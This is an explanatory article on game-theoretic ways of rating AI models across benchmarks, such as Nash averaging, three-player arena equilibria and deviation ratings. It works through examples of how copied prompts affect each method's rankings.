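Rules for sharing weight need a measure of how similar two prompts are, but another approach needs only the score matrix. It treats evaluation as a game in which one imaginary player picks models and another picks prompts, and rates the models by how they do when both players choose well. A copied prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the ratings.

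### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the first such rating for AI systems, Nash averaging. It uses a game in which one player picks a model to make the score high and the other picks a prompt to make it low. Each player can choose at random, with any probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own probabilities. A model's rating is its average score across the prompts, weighted by the prompt player's equilibrium probabilities.

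These are the scores in the game for X and Y:

| | Arithmetic prompt | Coding or writing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the prompt player puts weight w on arithmetic, X scores 0.5 + 0.4w and Y scores 0.7 − 0.1w. The model player will use whichever model scores higher, so the prompt player chooses w to make the higher score as low as possible. The minimum is at w = 0.4, where both models score 0.66. At a weight of one third, Y would score 0.667, and at one half, X would score 0.70. The model player's equilibrium mix is 20% X and 80% Y, which scores 0.66 on every prompt.

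On the original benchmark, the four arithmetic prompts share a total weight of 0.4, so each has 0.1. If someone copies each of them once, the eight resulting prompts have 0.05 each. Moving weight from a prompt to its exact copy doesn't change any model's score, so the prompt player's best total for arithmetic is still 0.4. X and Y therefore tie at 0.66 however many copies there are.

Nash averaging doesn't use the prompts' topics. X and Y have the same success rates on coding as on writing, so the method treats the two skills as copies of each other, and deleting every writing prompt would leave both ratings at 0.66. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a difference between tasks if it doesn't affect the models' performance. They recommend using it with a varied set of models.

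Their own example has three models and three tasks, plus a fourth task that is a slight variant of the third:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average, three or four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 | 85.06 |

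Adding the variant reverses the order of the plain averages. It doesn't change the Nash averages, because the prompt player puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on the variant. Task 2 also gets no weight, although no other result in the table resembles A's big lead on it.

### What the ties mean

Ties for first place are common in Nash averaging. If the model player mixes several models, they must all have the same score, since otherwise the player would drop the weaker ones. X and Y tie because each is better than the other at something and the prompt player's weights make these advantages cancel out, so the tie doesn't show that they are equally useful.

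Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first with the best programs, so the researchers concluded that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari, and that the set of games favoured skills the programs had. The result shows only that some mix of the 54 games gives no program an advantage over the human, which is a weaker claim.

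A small change in the results can also turn a tie into a large gap. Suppose Y's success rate on arithmetic rises from 60% to 69%. The prompt player then puts 49% of the weight on arithmetic, and the models tie at 0.695. If Y's rate rises to 71%, arithmetic is easier than coding and writing for both models, so the prompt player drops it entirely. Y then scores 0.70 and X scores 0.50, so Y's two-point improvement lowers X's score by nearly 20 points. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a small change in the data has only a small effect on how well the old mix performs, but they note that the equilibrium can change abruptly.

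### When a few tasks decide everything

The prompt player often gives no weight to most of the benchmark. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to their results for eight Atari programs, only four of the 54 games had any weight: Assault (0.36), Boxing (0.29), Breakout (0.26) and Venture (0.09). Four programs tied for first. When the researchers added a human and a player that moved at random, the weight shifted to Breakout and three new games, and the human replaced one of the four leaders.

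The same thing happened with language models. On *AgentBench*, which tests 25 models on eight kinds of task, GPT-4 led on every task except web shopping. The prompt player put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on a simulated household task, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Concentrated weights also make a rating less precise. If all tasks are equally noisy, a weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average of 1 / (sum of the squared weights) tasks. That is about 3.5 games for the Atari weights and 1.3 tasks for *AgentBench*. Nash averaging avoids counting repeated evidence, but in these two cases it also discards most of the rest.

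Scores must be on a common scale too. On raw Atari scores, the prompt player would choose only the skiing game, where every program scores below −10,000. Lanctot and colleagues' voting approach avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models on each task. Their preferred rule, maximal lotteries, is also a game, but both players pick models, and each player's payoff is the number of tasks their model wins minus the number it loses. Copies of a task still count towards this payoff. Y beats X on eight of the original twelve prompts, so X needs five extra arithmetic prompts to take the lead, compared with two under plain averaging.

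### Copies can still matter below first place

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that copying a prompt doesn't create or remove equilibria, apart from different ways of dividing weight among the copies. But when a game has several equilibria, their rule selects the one with the highest entropy (the most evenly spread mix), and copies can affect which one that is.

| | Arithmetic prompt | Coding prompt |
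|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A scores 0.8 whatever the prompt player does, so every mix of prompts is an equilibrium. The most even mix gives each prompt half the weight, and B and C tie at 0.5. If someone copies the arithmetic prompt, the most even mix gives each of the three prompts a third of the weight, so arithmetic gets two thirds in total and B leads C by 0.53 to 0.47. Copying a prompt doesn't change the leader's rating, because that rating is the same in every equilibrium, but it can change the order of the other models.

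### A game with three players

Liu and colleagues wanted a rating for arenas, where a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Their game has a prompt player and two model players, whom they call the king and the rebel. The payoffs are:

- **King:** the judge's preference for the king's model over the rebel's, from −1 for a clear loss to +1 for a clear win.
- **Rebel:** the opposite of the king's payoff, or −1 if both have picked the same model.
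- **Prompt player:** the size of the judge's preference, regardless of which model won.

The penalty for picking the same model stops the rebel from copying the king. The prompt player then looks for prompts that separate the two chosen models, because it no longer gains from prompts that are hard for every model.

A choice's rating is its regret, the amount its player would gain by switching to it while the other two players kept their equilibrium mixes. No player can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is 0. The published model ratings are the ratings of the king's choices. Models in the king's equilibrium mix are rated 0, and the others usually have negative ratings.

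To apply this to X and Y, suppose the judge's preference equals the gap between their success rates. The gap is 0.3 on arithmetic and 0.2 on everything else, so the prompt player always picks arithmetic. The king picks X, and the rebel picks Y to avoid the penalty. X's rating is 0. If the king switched to Y, both model players would have picked Y and the king's payoff would fall from 0.3 to 0, so Y's rating is −0.3.

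X wins clearly with any number of copies, but only because the widest gap decides the ranking when there are just two models, so arithmetic gets all the weight. Keeping only the prompts that best separate the models would give the same result. With more models, the players may need to mix prompts from several skills, and in Liu and colleagues' simulation these ratings did keep prompts and models more varied than Elo did.

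### Which equilibrium to use

In the two-player game, every equilibrium gives the leading model the same rating, but this isn't true with three players. Liu and colleagues' game on real data had 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes. The king picks Gemini 1.5 Pro in some of these, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash in others. The researchers also found 128 equilibria in which at least one player randomizes, each producing different ratings.

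The ratings need a rule that always picks the same equilibrium. A standard method starts with players who choose at random, gradually makes them favor better options more strongly, and follows the equilibrium as it changes. It usually starts from the mix with the highest Shannon entropy, which gives every option the same probability. If a player has options A and B, each starts at 1/2. Adding nine copies of B lowers A's starting probability to 1/11 and raises the total for all versions of B to 10/11, so the path may lead to a different equilibrium.

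Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses, and if both drive straight, each loses 12. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In two others, one driver always swerves and the other never does.

| | Total entropy with one "straight" option | Total entropy with two copies of "straight" |
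|---|---|---|
| Both drivers usually swerve | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| One swerves, the other goes straight | 0 | 0.693 |

A rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest entropy would choose the cautious one in the original game. With a second copy of "straight", it would choose one in which a driver never swerves, because that driver can add entropy by mixing the two identical options.

Liu and colleagues replace Shannon entropy with affinity entropy, which accounts for how similar the options are. Two options have a similarity of 1 if they give their player the same payoff whatever the others do, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the payoffs diverge. If options are either exact copies or completely different, the version in their experiments simplifies to

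affinity entropy = 1 − sum over groups of copies of (total weight of the group)².

This depends only on each group's total weight. With options A and B, it is highest when each has half the weight. With A and ten versions of B, it is highest when A has half and the ten versions share the other half, so the search starts from the same split between A and B as before.

### Five hundred adversarial copies

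Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, using existing answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on every prompt, four times in each order, making 544,000 judgments. Without copies, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. They drew the prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−10 × Gemini's average payoff on the prompt). A prompt averaging −0.5 was about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one averaging +0.5.

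With 250 copies, Gemini had already fallen well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies, when half the prompts were copies chosen to lower its rank. Versions of the method that used Shannon entropy did not produce stable rankings, which is good evidence that the choice of equilibrium matters in practice.

Gemini was also the judge, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. Such a preference would matter less for the comparison between rating methods. Elo and the equilibrium ratings used the same judgments, so a biased judge doesn't explain why copies changed one ranking and not the other.

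The eight judgments on each pair also compared the same two answers. Repeating the judgment reduces noise from the judge but doesn't show whether a model would do as well if it answered the prompt again. The prompt player seeks large gaps between models, so it will tend to favour prompts on which one model happened to give an unusually good or bad answer.

In a further test, the researchers added up to 1,000 near-copies by changing each payoff by a random amount of up to 0.01. The equilibrium ranking changed a little, while Elo again became increasingly skewed. The equilibrium ranking's stability seems to come from the game itself and probably has little to do with affinity entropy. With the paper's settings, even such small changes make the similarity between two prompts almost zero, so the near-copies would have counted as separate prompts at the start of the search. Real paraphrases may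 change the results much more than this noise, which is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1.

### A prompt's rating and its weight

The three-player game also rates prompts. A prompt's rating depends on how well it separates the models that the king and the rebel use at equilibrium. Its weight is how often the prompt player picks it. Copies have the same rating as the original, but they share its weight. In the X and Y example, every arithmetic prompt has a rating of 0, whether there are four or eight. If they share the weight equally, each has a weight of 1/4 when there are four and 1/8 when there are eight.

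In the version with 250 adversarial copies, Liu and colleagues found that prompts with high ratings usually had high weights, but many copied prompts had high ratings and much lower weights. A designer could use the two numbers together, because a high rating with a low weight can mean that a prompt separates the leading models well but repeats others in the set.

Unlike ordinary prompt separability, this rating can be high for a prompt that separates only the first-place model from the second, because the prompt player gains only by separating the models in play. In the examples Liu and colleagues give, low-rated prompts often failed to separate the strong models. But they acknowledge that the model rankings under this method depend mainly on a small set of prompts.

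### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. It uses a looser kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which an imaginary coordinator draws a combination of two models and a prompt at random and tells each player what to pick. The coordinator's plan is an equilibrium if no player could gain by ignoring it and always making the same choice. A choice's deviation gain is how much its player would gain, on average, by always making that choice instead of following the plan, so at an equilibrium every deviation gain is zero or negative.

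Many plans can have the same deviation gains, so Marris and colleagues fix the gains and don't need to pick a particular plan:

1. Find the plans that make the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Fix any gains that can't go lower, and use them as the ratings of those choices.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until every one has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, and there are at most as many rounds as choices. A copied prompt adds a condition identical to an existing one, so it doesn't change the gains that the plans can achieve. The result is unique for any number of players, and it would also keep B and C tied in the example where copying an arithmetic prompt changed their Nash averages.

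Rating methods that ignore copies can still rank models differently. Copying the arithmetic prompts doesn't change the ratings any of these methods gives X and Y, but the methods' scales aren't comparable.

| Method | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, original twelve prompts | 63.3% | 66.7% | Y |
| Plain average, each arithmetic prompt copied once | 70.0% | 65.0% | X |
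| Nash averaging | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tie |
| Three-player equilibrium rating | 0 | −0.30 | X |
| Deviation rating | −0.044 | −0.067 | X |

Y leads if the three skills count equally, but none of the three game-based methods puts it first. Although these methods ignore copies, they don't restore the original weights, because each game replaces them with new ones that depend on the payoffs.

Marris and colleagues tested their method on *LiveBench* results from August 2024, which cover 18 tasks. Each model player's payoff was its model's score on the chosen task minus the other model's, and the prompt player's was the size of that difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first but had different strengths. For example, Claude did well at generating code and Gemini at summarising. A plain average and Elo gave almost the same ratings as each other, and both separated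 the four models.

Marris and colleagues argue that it makes sense to group such models because separating them requires a further assumption about which skills matter. Grouping is useful for a general overview, but someone who mainly needs summaries would learn more from the models' summarization scores. In this test, the ratings are also protected only against copies of whole tasks. Each task's score is an average over its prompts, so repeating a prompt within a task could still change the ratings.

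### An experiment with cloned models

Copies of models can distort ratings too. An Elo rating depends on the opponents a model meets, so adding many versions of a weak opponent helps the models that beat it most easily. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods handle this when results arrive gradually. In each of 10,000 rounds, an algorithm picked a task and two models, received their scores and updated its ranking.

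The data were artificial, so the researchers knew the correct ranking. They started with eight models and 50 tasks, then added eight near-copies of the models and measured how well each method ranked the original eight. These are some of the average errors over all rounds:

| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, eight models | Pairs in the wrong order, with eight clones added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2% | 0.3% |
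| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Nash averaging, recalculated from all results | 8.8% | 11.6% |

Nash averaging was the worst of the 16 methods in the test with clones, although its main advantage is resistance to copies. A version that updated its mix gradually did much better, with 1.0% of pairs in the wrong order. Lanctot and colleagues explain that the prompt player gives more weight to tasks with low scores, and the ranking on those tasks can be far from the correct one.

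The experiment is weak evidence about repeated prompts, because the researchers cloned models rather than tasks. Cloning models does not in itself distort a plain average, since each model's average uses only its own scores. The small increase in the average's error probably came from spreading the same number of rounds over twice as many models. The design also favours averaging, because each task's ranking was a random variation on the correct one, so no task type was overrepresented.

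On real Atari results without clones, the plain average put 26% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10.6% for the gradual version of Nash averaging and 1.1% for Elo. The researchers had no independent correct ranking, so they used the one that agreed best with the rankings on individual games. That choice favours methods that count every game, but the results still show that Nash averaging can be much less accurate than a simpler method such as Elo when there are no copied prompts.

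### Who should set the weights?

Game-based ratings don't reflect demand, because popular requests get no extra weight for being repeated. Marris and colleagues reply that an arena's visitors may not represent everyone who uses language models, and that developers who follow its ranking may neglect abilities the visitors rarely test. This is a good reason not to treat an arena's mix of prompts as a universal target, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium mix is closer to what other people need.

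Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the evaluator, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights. As with shared weights, the evaluator could compromise by fixing each skill's total weight first and using the game only within each skill. That would keep Y ahead of X and limit how much weight a few unusual prompts could take from other skills.

Such a compromise would not solve the problem of near-copies. The guarantees cover only prompts with identical results, and variants of a template rarely produce identical results. In Nash averaging, the prompt player can exploit even random differences between variants. Suppose ten variants are equally hard for a model, and the evaluator measures its success rate on each with a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 8 points too low, so a prompt player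 who picks that variant will make the model look worse than it is. Adding variants makes this problem worse, unless the evaluator merges them first or collects more answers to each.

### The cost of a complete table

The three-player game requires a result for every pair of models on every prompt. With 17 models there are 136 pairs per prompt, and with 100 there would be 4,950. Liu and colleagues report that their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware. They acknowledge that larger games would be difficult and collecting the judgments can be expensive.

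Chatbot Arena's score matrix is missing too many entries for this method, so Marris and colleagues used *LiveBench*. They also show how to use fewer judgments when each answer has its own score, since subtracting one model's score from another's gives the result for that pair. For 17 models and 500 prompts, this takes 8,500 scores, compared with 68,000 pairwise comparisons even if the judge sees each pair of answers only once. This shortcut doesn't work when a judge can only say which of two answers is better.

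Major public rankings, including those of Arena, Artificial Analysis and OpenVLM, still use averages or Bradley-Terry ratings.
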